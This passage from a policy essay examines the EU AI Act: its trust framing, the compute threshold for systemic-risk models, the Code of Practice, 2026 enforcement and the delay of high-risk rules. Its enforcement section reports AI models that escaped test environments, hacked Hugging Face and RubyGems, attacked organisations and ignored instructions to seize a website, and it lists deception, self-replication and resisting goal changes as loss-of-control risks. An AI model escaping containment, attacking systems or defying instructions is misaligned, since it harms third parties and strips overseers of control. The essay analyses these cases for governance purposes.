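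*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment of Trust* offers a third reply. It presents the Act as a system of governance that people can trust with the help of signs such as the CE marking, which high-risk systems carry to show that they conform to the Act. The idea is reasonable, since shoppers rely on the same mark on a toaster without knowing anything about wiring. But on a hiring tool, the mark is based on the provider's own assessment, and the employer is the one who sees it.

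### Institutionalised distrust

Laux has since proposed starting from distrust. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), he borrows the sociologist Piotr Sztompka's observation that democracies build distrust into their institutions. Voters can trust a government more safely because elections, courts and limited terms are there in case it abuses its power.

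Laux applies this to the people who oversee AI. Research suggests they are unreliable, because they may lack the necessary skill or have bad incentives. A recruiter whose manager counts applications per hour, for example, has a strong incentive to confirm the AI tool's decisions. Laux offers six principles for designing oversight on the assumption that overseers will fail. Two of these are that overseers should justify their decisions and serve for limited periods. An employer could make recruiters write down why they agreed with a sample of rejections, and regularly change who does the checking.

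The same reasoning applies to the judgement of acceptable risk. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt had already pointed out that where the Act provides for an outside assessor, called a notified body, the provider generally chooses and pays it. An assessor who hopes for repeat business has a reason to be lenient. A law designed around distrust could let an authority choose the assessor, and could require one for hiring tools, which do not need one at present. This would cost more, and small companies would find the cost hardest to bear.

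Stricter checks could also lower trust. Laux and colleagues cite O'Neill, who says that when Britain required detailed annual reports to Parliament on the use of animals in laboratories, the reports seemed only to increase the public's mistrust of scientists and drug companies. That is a failure if the policy aims at uptake, but if it aims at well-placed trust, whether it failed depends on what the reports revealed. An employer who published the figures of 80 and 60 might lose some applicants, but those applicants would know why they were staying away.

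## How catastrophic risk entered the Act: general-purpose models and the Code of Practice

A company that assesses a hiring tool under Article 9 of the AI Act knows how employers will use it, but the developer of a large language model doesn't have that knowledge, because one customer will use the model to rank applicants, another to write advertisements and a third to look for security holes in a bank's software. The Act has separate rules for such general-purpose models, which contain almost everything in the law about catastrophic risk and were not in the Commission's 2021 proposal.

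### A law organised by intended use

In the proposal, whether a system was high-risk depended mainly on its "intended purpose", the use its provider had in mind. Suppose a company sold access to a text model and described it only as a tool for completing text. That use was not on the high-risk list, so the company would have had no duties. If a start-up then built exam-marking software on the model, the start-up would have become the provider of a high-risk system. It would have had to document training data it had never seen and correct faults in a model it could not change. The Commission mentioned pre-trained models only in a recital, where it asked their suppliers to cooperate with providers "as appropriate".

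General-purpose models already existed when the Commission drafted the Act. OpenAI had opened GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to outside developers in June 2020. But the Commission modelled the Act on product safety law, which works well for lifts and pacemakers because each has a known use.

Classifying AI systems by their intended use works badly for catastrophic risk. No developer would list helping someone make a nerve agent, or a model copying itself to another server, as an intended use. These dangers depend on what a model can do rather than its intended use.

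### From exemption to duty

Slovenia, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2021, first put general-purpose AI into the text, and did so in order to exempt it. Over the next two years the legislators moved a long way from that position:

| Text | What it asked of a general-purpose developer |
|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | Nothing specific |
| Council draft, November 2021 | Nothing, unless the developer itself sold the system for a high-risk use |
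| Council position, December 2022 | Adapted high-risk requirements if customers might put the system to a high-risk use, but nothing if the developer had excluded all such uses in good faith |
| Parliament position, June 2023 | For every "foundation model": reduce foreseeable risks, test with independent experts, and register the model in an EU database |
| French, German and Italian paper, November 2023 | Follow a code of conduct and publish a description of each model, with no penalties at first |
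| Deal, December 2023 | Documentation for nearly all models, and safety duties for the most capable |

In its August 2021 comments on the proposal, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, had asked for general-purpose systems to be covered. One of its founders, Jaan Tallinn, had been a member of the expert group. But much of its public case was that an exemption would leave small European companies responsible for faults in models built by large American ones. The Council gave a similar reason for its 2022 position, a fair sharing of responsibility along the supply chain, and neither argument relied on a claim about public trust or catastrophe.

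It is hard to tell how much the campaign achieved. The Council changed direction in 2022, under the French and Czech presidencies, but no public document shows who persuaded it. Companies were lobbying the other way. According to a document TIME later published, OpenAI told EU officials in September 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although customers could use it in high-risk ways.

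OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before ministers adopted the Council's position. General-purpose AI was already on the agenda, but ChatGPT made it much more urgent for Parliament, which was still writing its own text. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Twelve members of Parliament working on the Act responded in April with their own letter, promising rules to steer very powerful AI in a human-centric, safe and trustworthy direction. They kept the earlier term "trustworthy" and added "safe".

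Parliament adopted its position in June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. It wanted developers to make foundation models predictable, secure and "corrigible", meaning that people could correct them. The term comes from research on AI that might resist correction. The duties would have covered all foundation models, regardless of capability.

### The resistance of France, Germany and Italy

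By October 2023 the negotiators were discussing a stricter tier for the most capable models. In November France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models, and a negotiating meeting broke down. In a joint paper the three governments argued that the risks come from how AI is used, not from the technology itself. They preferred "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, with sanctions added later only if companies repeatedly broke the codes.

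France and Germany each had a young company to protect, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising Mistral and publicly opposed the rules. The governments' worry about cost was reasonable, since a start-up with thirty employees can't pay for the tests that Google can.

Their argument about applications was weaker. It works for the exam-marking tool, which a company sells and an authority can inspect. But if a model can help an attacker design a weapon, the attacker will not carry out a conformity assessment. Only the developer can test for that ability before release.

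The deal negotiators reached on 9 December 2023 kept binding duties but limited the demanding ones to models with "systemic risk". It set a threshold of computing power to identify the models likely to pose that risk. This met much of the objection about cost, because the models Mistral had released by then fell far below the threshold. According to the Commission, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini were above it.

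### Systemic risk and the compute threshold

Under Article 3, a systemic risk is one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The mention of the market reflects the Act's legal basis. Finally, the risk must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, as it would if a fault in one model carried over into 5,000 products built on it. The definition is broad enough to cover both engineered pandemics and mass disinformation.

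High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the technology improves. Article 51 presumes that a model has them if its developer used more than 10^25 operations, or elementary calculations, to train it. For the main stage of training, engineers estimate the number like this:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

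Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve it. Three hypothetical models show how it works:

| Model | Parameters used per token | Tokens | Operations | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-sized | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |
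| Large | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Very large, but activates only a twentieth of its 1 trillion parameters at a time | 50 billion | 20 trillion | 6 × 10^24 | No |

The developer must also count the computation it spends on later training and on generating artificial training data. A developer whose model passes the threshold, or will pass it, must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that a majority of the Commission's scientific advisers can prompt this by issuing an alert.

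Article 55 gives developers of these models four additional duties:

- Evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and document the tests.
- Assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, sale or use.
- Record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, "without undue delay".
- Protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack.

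Recital 110 describes the dangers in more detail. It mentions chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, interference with critical infrastructure, and models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models". It also refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". In 2019, the expert group had removed its explanation of similar dangers.

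Legislators borrowed most of these phrases about catastrophic risk from international diplomacy on AI safety. The words on control come from the declaration that governments signed at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023, and the words on self-replication come from a code of conduct that the G7 countries had published two days earlier. Legislators acknowledged the borrowing in the recital by referring to "international approaches". Neither "trust" nor "trustworthy" appears in the recital or in Articles 51 to 55, and the case for the duties does not depend on whether Europeans trust AI or want to use more of it.

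### Does computing power still track capability?

The threshold was always a rough measure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls compute an imperfect proxy for risk, partly because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less of it. If the compute needed halved every year, a capability that took 10^25 operations in 2023 would take about 1.25 × 10^24 in 2026, and a developer could reach it without having to notify anyone.

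Training methods have changed too. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI and writers from a Google DeepMind policy newsletter noted that when legislators drafted the Act, pre-training, the first stage of training, used 90% to 99% of all training computation. Developers have since come to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. OpenAI's o1 probably took less than 10% more computation than GPT-4o, the model it was most likely built on, but its score on a test of graduate-level science rose from 48% to 77%. A developer could make a similar improvement to a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations and bring the total to 9.9 × 10^24, which is still below the Act's threshold.

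More evidence came from inside the industry in December 2026. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, answers a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Pachocki wanted laboratories to adopt limits based partly on pretraining loss, and to hold back at each limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text after pre-training, so lower is better. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls it an excellent research tool but objects that it misses everything models learn from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives some of the figures:

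| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on a capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A regulator judging these models by loss would have worried most about GPT-4.5, even though it scores below both o1 and o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

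Kaplan's post is about loss. The Act's measure is better in one respect, because it includes the computation used for reinforcement learning, but it counts every operation equally, even if one kind of training adds far more capability per operation than another. According to oaoage, Anthropic also fears that a limit on loss would push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. The EU threshold creates less of that incentive, because laboratories that pass it take on duties but do not have to stop.

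The Act's threshold of 10^25 operations has probably covered the leading models so far. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. Most of them could still be above 10^25. California's law on frontier AI uses 10^26, which would exclude most of them on these figures. The EU was therefore wise to choose the lower number, but the models that took far fewer than 10^26 operations may not be much above it.

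Compute also has practical advantages. Developers know roughly how much they will use before training begins, and inspectors can check the figure afterwards. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that large training runs need scarce chips and energy, which regulators can track. Epoch AI suggests using compute to decide which models deserve a closer look, rather than to predict exactly what they can do. The Act's approach is close to this, since the legal test is capability and the compute threshold creates only a presumption. The Commission may change the threshold without a new law. As compute becomes less informative, though, the Commission must rely more on its power to designate smaller models, which requires testing what they can do.

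### The Code of Practice

Article 55 requires developers to reduce systemic risks but doesn't specify how. The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice on 10 July 2025 to provide that detail. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all developers of general-purpose models. The third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to those whose models pose systemic risk. Developers must show that they comply with the Act, either by following the Code or in some other way.

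Nine independent experts wrote the safety chapter. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the groups responsible for it. Bengio is one of the founders of modern machine learning and has often warned of human extinction. Schaake was a member of Parliament in 2016, when she and two colleagues proposed deleting the warning about human survival.

Around 1,000 people from companies, universities and civil society took part in the process and commented on drafts, but the experts decided the wording. Anyone who objected to a passage therefore had to persuade the chairs, whereas a few members of the 2019 expert group could block one.

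The chapter names four risks that developers always have to assess:

- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk:* a model makes attacks or accidents easier or more harmful.
- *Loss of control:* people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- *Cyber offence:* a model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, for instance on power grids.
- *Harmful manipulation:* someone uses a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

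The Code lists possible causes of loss of control, such as a model's deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in its goals. This is much more specific than the expert group's question about a stop button. Large-scale discrimination was on the list of risks in early drafts but was later removed. Developers now have to consider it only when they look for further risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Civil society groups objected, with some reason, because discrimination by AI had already happened when most of the four listed risks were still largely prospective.

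Suppose a developer has a new model that is unusually good at programming. Under the Code, it would go through these steps:

| Step | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Identify | It takes the four named risks, looks for others, and describes how each might happen, such as a criminal using the model to break into a hospital |
| Analyse | It tests the model on simulated networks, normally with the help of outside evaluators, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be |
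| Judge | It compares the result with risk tiers it defined in advance, leaving a margin for error |
| Reduce | It trains the model to refuse attacks, monitors use, and protects the model from thieves |
| Decide | It releases the model only if it finds the remaining risk acceptable; otherwise it restricts the model, holds it back or adds safeguards and assesses it again |
| Report | It sends the AI Office a report on the model, normally before release |

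The Code again relies on the idea of acceptable risk, and the developer again decides what counts as acceptable. A developer that wants to release its model could define a tier so that the model just falls inside it. The Code makes this harder than Article 9 does, because the developer has to justify the tiers in writing and the AI Office reads the justification. But the developer does not need the office's approval before releasing the model.

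The safety chapter quotes Article 1's phrase about the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI among its objectives, but the procedure does not depend on it. A developer would have to run the same tests however much or little people trusted its model.

The list of signatories the Commission published in August 2025 included more than two dozen companies, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticised the rest as harmful to innovation. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the Act, but it was still bound by Article 55.

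### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* that the Commission would rely in the meantime on alerts from a panel of independent scientists. The Commission announced the members only on 1 June 2026, in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (European Commission, 2026), so the panel had no members for ten of the twelve months. The 60 experts listed include Bengio, Samwald, Miles Brundage and Charlotte Stix.

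The AI Office was also short of people. Agence Europe reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, and Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people.

The Commission has the legal power to demand information, test models itself, order a developer to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). It can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with sales of EUR 40 billion could owe EUR 1.2 billion. It can also fine a company for giving misleading answers.

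The powers took effect on 2 August 2026, during a series of incidents. In July OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic had disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Cornelißen counts more than 30 recipients and says the requests went mainly to companies not already in informal contact with the office.

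More incidents came to light in September. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reported that thousands of OpenAI agents had allegedly ignored instructions and taken control of a website in May. OpenAI filed an incident report on that case but not on its agents' attack on the software repository RubyGems the same month, as the Commission confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*. Euractiv adds that the law does not make clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. Until that is settled, the office will tend to learn of such cases when the company or an outside researcher chooses to publish them.

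On 11 September Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to "get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models. By then the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control, model monitoring, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build more capable AI. The expert group had called this a speculative concern in its 2018 draft.

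A few days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had found insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The AI Office asked, among other things, whether the companies ran their models in environments the models could not escape. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

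Officials justified all this almost entirely in terms of safety and control. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). The older argument about trust survived in general statements about the law. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* promises people and businesses "greater confidence in the technology", but its discussion of the most advanced models covers weapons, cyber offence and loss of control.

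By early December the Commission had not fined anyone or restricted a model over these incidents. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. A spokesperson would say only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

The companies may have a good legal defence, because the incidents happened during tests and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) argues that this exempts unreleased models from the Act's duties. The Commission can reply that Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use. That reply is fairly strong for a model the company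 later sells, since the company must then answer for how the model was developed, but much weaker for one it never releases.

The charts that Kaplan published include three internal Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 reported that Anthropic had released none of them and that the November model was much more capable than the best one it had on sale. If the companies' reading is right, a developer that considers a model too dangerous to release can keep using it internally with no duty under Article 55 to assess whether it might escape.

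## The postponement of 2025 and 2026, and whether rules build trust and use

While the Commission was preparing to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, EU legislators were postponing the rules for high-risk systems. The high-risk rules were the core of the "ecosystem of trust" that the Commission had promised in 2020. Both sides of the dispute appealed to trust. By then there was enough evidence to test parts of the claim that rules create trust and trust leads to use.

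### Why the Commission asked for more time

The rules for uses such as hiring and credit scoring were due to start on 2 August 2026, but companies still had no official standards to follow. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, according to a timeline by Parliament's research service (EPRS, *AI Act*, 2025). The standards bodies missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and an extended one in August. Some governments had also not yet appointed the authorities to enforce the rules.

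By the summer of 2025, companies were pressing for a delay. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported on an open letter whose backers included leaders of Airbus, BNP Paribas, Mercedes-Benz and Philips. Poland, which then chaired the Council, had already suggested that the EU "stop the clock". Reuters' *EU to delay 'high risk' AI rules until 2027* (2025) listed the Commission's aims as cutting red tape, heading off criticism from large technology companies and making Europe more competitive.

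The Commission presented its bill, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would make the rules' start date depend on when the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready. The rules would apply six months after that confirmation to listed uses such as hiring, and twelve months after it to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Without confirmation, they would still apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the regulated products.

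The Commission justified the delay by citing the cost to companies and public bodies, and estimated that the whole bill could save EUR 297 to 433 million. It carried out no impact assessment because it considered the changes technical. The estimate covers only savings, so it leaves out any loss of protection or trust that a later start might cause.

The Commission had argued for the law using a doubtful estimate that common rules would bring benefits of EUR 294.9 billion, but it did not consider this estimate when weighing the delay. If even 1% of that sum depended on starting the high-risk rules on time, the delay would cost almost seven times its largest estimated saving.

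A defender of the Commission could answer that it had always promised *clear* rules, and that rules without standards are not clear. This answer is consistent with the 2020 White Paper, but anyone who gives it also concedes that a law can slow the use of AI by making it more expensive. The Commission had largely left out this effect when it argued that rules would increase uptake.

### What Parliament and the Council adopted

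Parliament and the Council accepted the delay but replaced the conditional start with fixed dates. The German industry federation BDI also wanted a fixed date so that companies could plan. The consumer organisation BEUC opposed the delay but asked that any extension at least be unconditional and non-renewable.

| Subject | Commission's proposal | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the high-risk rules | When the Commission confirms that support is ready, with two final dates | The two final dates |
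| Staff knowledge of AI | Governments and the Commission encourage training; companies lose their general duty | Companies must support training but need not guarantee any level of knowledge |
| Public register of systems on the high-risk list that a provider considers harmless | No duty to register | Duty kept, but the entry no longer includes the provider's reasons or the countries of sale |
| Extra time to mark AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | Six months | Four months |
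| New bans | None | AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, and AI that makes child sexual abuse material |

The AlgorithmWatch analysis *The AI Omnibus* accepts that the harms behind the new bans are severe, but warns that a "headline ban" should not distract from the weaker safeguards elsewhere. The dates now in force, from the European Union's official text and the research service's timeline, are:

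| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including disclosure of chatbots; fines for general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | The two new bans; marking of AI-generated content by systems that were on sale before August |
| 2 August 2027 | Every member state should have a "sandbox", where companies test AI under supervision |
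| 2 December 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses, 16 months late |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, 12 months late |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

For some private systems, the delay could last much longer. If a company first sells a hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same version after December without meeting the high-risk requirements. It has to comply only if it significantly changes the design. This spares companies from reassessing old products, but it rewards those that launch just before the deadline. It could also discourage improvements. A company that finds its tool rejecting too many people with career breaks might hesitate to redesign it, because the redesign could trigger those requirements.

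### How each side used the word "trust"

Supporters of the delay mostly argued that companies could not follow the law as it stood. The technology lobby DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) calls for a law that is "credible, predictable and workable across sectors" and argues that companies could not realistically comply without standards and authorities. Supporters also promised to maintain trust. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL's *Position paper on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) asks for simpler rules "while preserving high standards of safety and trust".

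Several supporters of the delay wanted to go further. ERT (2026), which represents large European industrial companies, welcomed the delay but called for "further ambition". CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, wanted the EU to raise the computing threshold for models with systemic risk, according to Euronews (2025). Supporters expected companies to use more AI because the rules would cost them less, but few claimed that a delay would itself make the public trust AI more.

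Opponents of the delay adopted the Commission's old argument. In July 2025, before the Commission had published its bill, 52 organisations and academics signed EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025). They wrote that the EU had tried to put "fundamental rights, regulatory certainty and consumer trust at the center" and that reopening the law would undermine that effort. They described consumer and fundamental rights as Europe's "real competitive advantage", much as the Commission had called ethical AI a European trademark in 2019.

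BEUC's *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) warns that the bill would "erode trust in digital products and services". According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the EU's data protection authorities said that the plan to stop registering systems that providers had exempted from the high-risk rules would undermine accountability and public trust. *A call to EU legislators*, an open letter published by the European Disability Forum, explains that if a company can leave the high-risk category without telling anyone, the people its system judges cannot challenge the decision.

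That is a good reason to keep the register, but it does not show that the public's trust would fall without it. Most people have probably never heard of the register, and they cannot lose trust over the removal of a safeguard they do not know about. Neither EDRi nor BEUC cited a survey or an experiment for its claim about trust, and the Commission had cited none in 2018 either.

Opponents had stronger arguments that did not depend on trust. In April 2026, EDRi (2026) and 40 other organisations sent legislators a letter asking them to reject the bill, and it never uses the word "trust". They objected that the Commission had skipped an impact assessment and that people would go longer without protection from AI in places such as schools. A faulty system that marks a pupil down harms her whether or not she trusted it.

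BEUC also argued that the companies asking for a delay were largely to blame for the late standards. Its evidence was mainly earlier complaints by civil society groups, and the standards committee's work was difficult anyway. But the Commission's conditional start date would have given companies on the committee a reason to work slowly. The fixed dates remove much of that incentive, although companies could still hope for another amendment.

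Not all of the law's critics wanted it to start sooner. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the changes are mostly cosmetic, so the EU has only delayed the problem. If so, companies will face the same burden in December 2027. BEUC could also be right that people will by then have gone 16 months without protections that companies could have started to provide, since a requirement can be expensive and still prevent harm.

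### Do rules make AI trustworthy, and can people tell?

The first step of the Commission's argument is that rules make AI trustworthy. Nobody can yet test this on high-risk systems, because legislators postponed the requirements and no company has had to meet them. Any rise or fall in trust up to 2026 is therefore not evidence of how well those requirements work.

In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about AI certification labels in imagined situations. Labels increased trust and stated willingness to use AI, especially when more was at stake. This is some of the best evidence for the Commission's argument, but participants only said what they would do with a labelled system and did not have to live with its decisions. Labels can also be dangerous, because a label that raises trust would presumably do so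 on a bad product too.

Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues got a different result in an online experiment, *In Seal We Trust?* (2024). Seals generally did not change participants' trust in an AI system, but trust rose among those who trusted the institution that issued the seal. The effect of the Act's CE marking on a hiring tool may therefore depend on whether people trust the company selling it.

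A closer comparison is the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. For *Did the GDPR increase trust in data collectors?* (2022), Bauer, Gerdon and colleagues surveyed the same people in Germany before and after the law took effect. They also ran an experiment that gave some participants information about the law. Neither method supported the idea that the GDPR had increased trust in organisations that collect data.

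The study covers one country and a short period, so trust could have grown later as people saw the law enforced. It also does not measure whether data was safer. But the Commission had modelled its claim about AI on this law, and the expected effect did not appear in the most direct test.

### Do people who want rules trust AI more?

Many Europeans view AI at work positively and still want rules for it. In a Eurobarometer survey of more than 26,000 people in spring 2024, 62% viewed robots and AI at work positively, and 84% agreed that AI at work needs careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency.

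The largest study of trust is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), by Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne with the consultancy KPMG. They surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025:

| What they asked about | Share of people |
|---|---|
| Willing to trust AI systems | 46% |
| Use AI regularly | 66% |
| Think regulation of AI is needed | 70% |
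| Think current laws and safeguards are adequate | 43% |
| Would be more willing to trust an AI system with assurances such as human oversight or independent checks | 83% |

The 83% reflects what people predicted about themselves, though it is often quoted as proof that regulation will create trust. Such a prediction is easy to make, since hardly anyone would say that independent checks would discourage them. In the German study, researchers examined trust when a real law arrived and found no increase.

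The Melbourne researchers' earlier study of 17 countries provides better evidence. In its statistical model, the belief that laws and safeguards were adequate was the strongest predictor of trust in AI. This fits the Commission's view that rules build trust, but there are other explanations. Someone who generally trusts institutions will tend to trust both the law and the companies it covers. People who already like AI may also assume that someone is regulating it. A survey that asks each person once cannot separate these explanations.

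In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Pew ran the survey before the Commission proposed the delay, so repeating it could show whether the EU's reputation suffered, as opponents of the delay predicted.

Comparisons between regions do little to show whether rules build trust. Ipsos's 2026 survey of 32 countries found people in Europe and North America more nervous about AI, and people in Asia and Latin America more excited. Europe has the most extensive AI law and the United States has no comparable federal law, yet people in both places are nervous. This does not show that the EU's law failed, because voters' nervousness may be why the EU passed it.

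### Does trust lead to use?

Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, asks companies with at least ten employees whether they use any AI technology. The share that do rose from 8% in 2023 to 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025, before the high-risk rules applied. In 2025, 55% of large companies used AI but only 17% of small ones did. The share was 42% in Denmark and about 5% in Romania, although the same AI Act covers both countries.

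Danes also tend to trust institutions more than Romanians do, which could support the Commission's argument, but Danish companies have more money, digital equipment and staff with the right skills. Eurostat found that companies that had considered AI and decided against it most often cited a lack of expertise. Many also cited uncertainty about the legal consequences, which supports clear rules, but as a way to give companies confidence in the law rather than to build public trust in AI.

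Ordinary people also adopted AI quickly. In 2025, about a third of people aged 16 to 74 in the EU had used generative AI in the previous three months, according to Eurostat. The Melbourne researchers found that in the 17 countries they had surveyed before, the share of people who saw AI as trustworthy fell from 63% to 56% between 2022 and 2024. Over the same period, the share of employees who said their organisation used AI rose from 34% to 71%.

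Trust may still matter, because use might have grown even faster if trust had not fallen. Better and cheaper products could have outweighed the effect of distrust. But the figures contradict the Commission's stronger claim in 2019 that trust is a prerequisite.

More people use AI regularly (66%) than are willing to trust it (46%). Even if everyone willing to trust AI used it regularly, 20 in every 100 people would be regular users who are not willing to trust it. That would be about 30% of regular users, and the real share is higher if some of the people willing to trust AI do not use it regularly.

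Programmers are an extreme case. In the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, 84% of respondents used AI tools in their work or planned to. But 46% distrusted the accuracy of the tools and only 33% trusted it. There are several possible explanations for heavy use without trust:

- *They can check.* A programmer can run the code and see whether it works. This is reliance with supervision, and distrust makes it safer.
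- *They have no choice.* An employer may require the tool, or a competitor may be faster with it.
- *Someone else bears the risk.* A recruiter who doubts a hiring tool may use it anyway because it saves an hour, while the applicant loses the job.
- *They mean different things.* People may trust AI to summarise an email and not to diagnose an illness, but a survey asks them about "AI".

Only the first of these is reassuring, and it is less common than one would hope. In the Melbourne study, 66% of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without checking it. A government that measured only uptake would count a recruiter who used AI carelessly as a success, along with a programmer who used it carefully.

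### What would count as evidence

A survey showing that people who trust AI use it more would not prove that trust increases use, because using a good product can also create trust. Researchers would need to change what people know about a system and then see whether their use of it changes.

Suppose researchers ask job applicants to choose between a tool and a human recruiter. One tool has passed an independent assessment and another has failed it. Without any information, 70 in 100 applicants choose the tool in either case. The researchers then tell other applicants the result. These are three hypothetical outcomes:

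| Outcome | Choose the tool that passed | Choose the tool that failed |
|---|---|---|
| The information helps people place trust well | 85 | 40 |
| Any official-looking assessment reassures people | 85 | 85 |
| The information makes no difference | 70 | 70 |

Only the first outcome would support the defensible version of the Commission's argument. If half of all tools failed, average use would at first drop from 70 to 62.5 in 100, even though people were making better choices. Use would recover only if companies improved the bad tools or authorities removed them. The second outcome would lead to the highest use, but it would mean the policy was serving as a form of advertising.

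The new timetable offers a chance to test the argument outside the laboratory. From December 2027 the rules will cover hiring tools but not, for example, most tools that recommend products to shoppers. If the argument is right, trust and voluntary use should grow more for the tools the rules cover, especially among people who know about the rules. If use grows equally fast for both kinds of tool, or grows only because employers have bought more of them, that would count against the argument. Researchers would have to start measuring before the rules apply, and survey job applicants as well as the companies that buy the tools.

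## Did the trust framing crowd out catastrophic risk? A comparison with Britain

A more serious complaint about the trust framing is that it took attention away from catastrophic risk. On this view, officials spent 2018 to 2022 asking how to make people comfortable with AI, which left them little time to ask whether it could cause mass deaths or escape human control.

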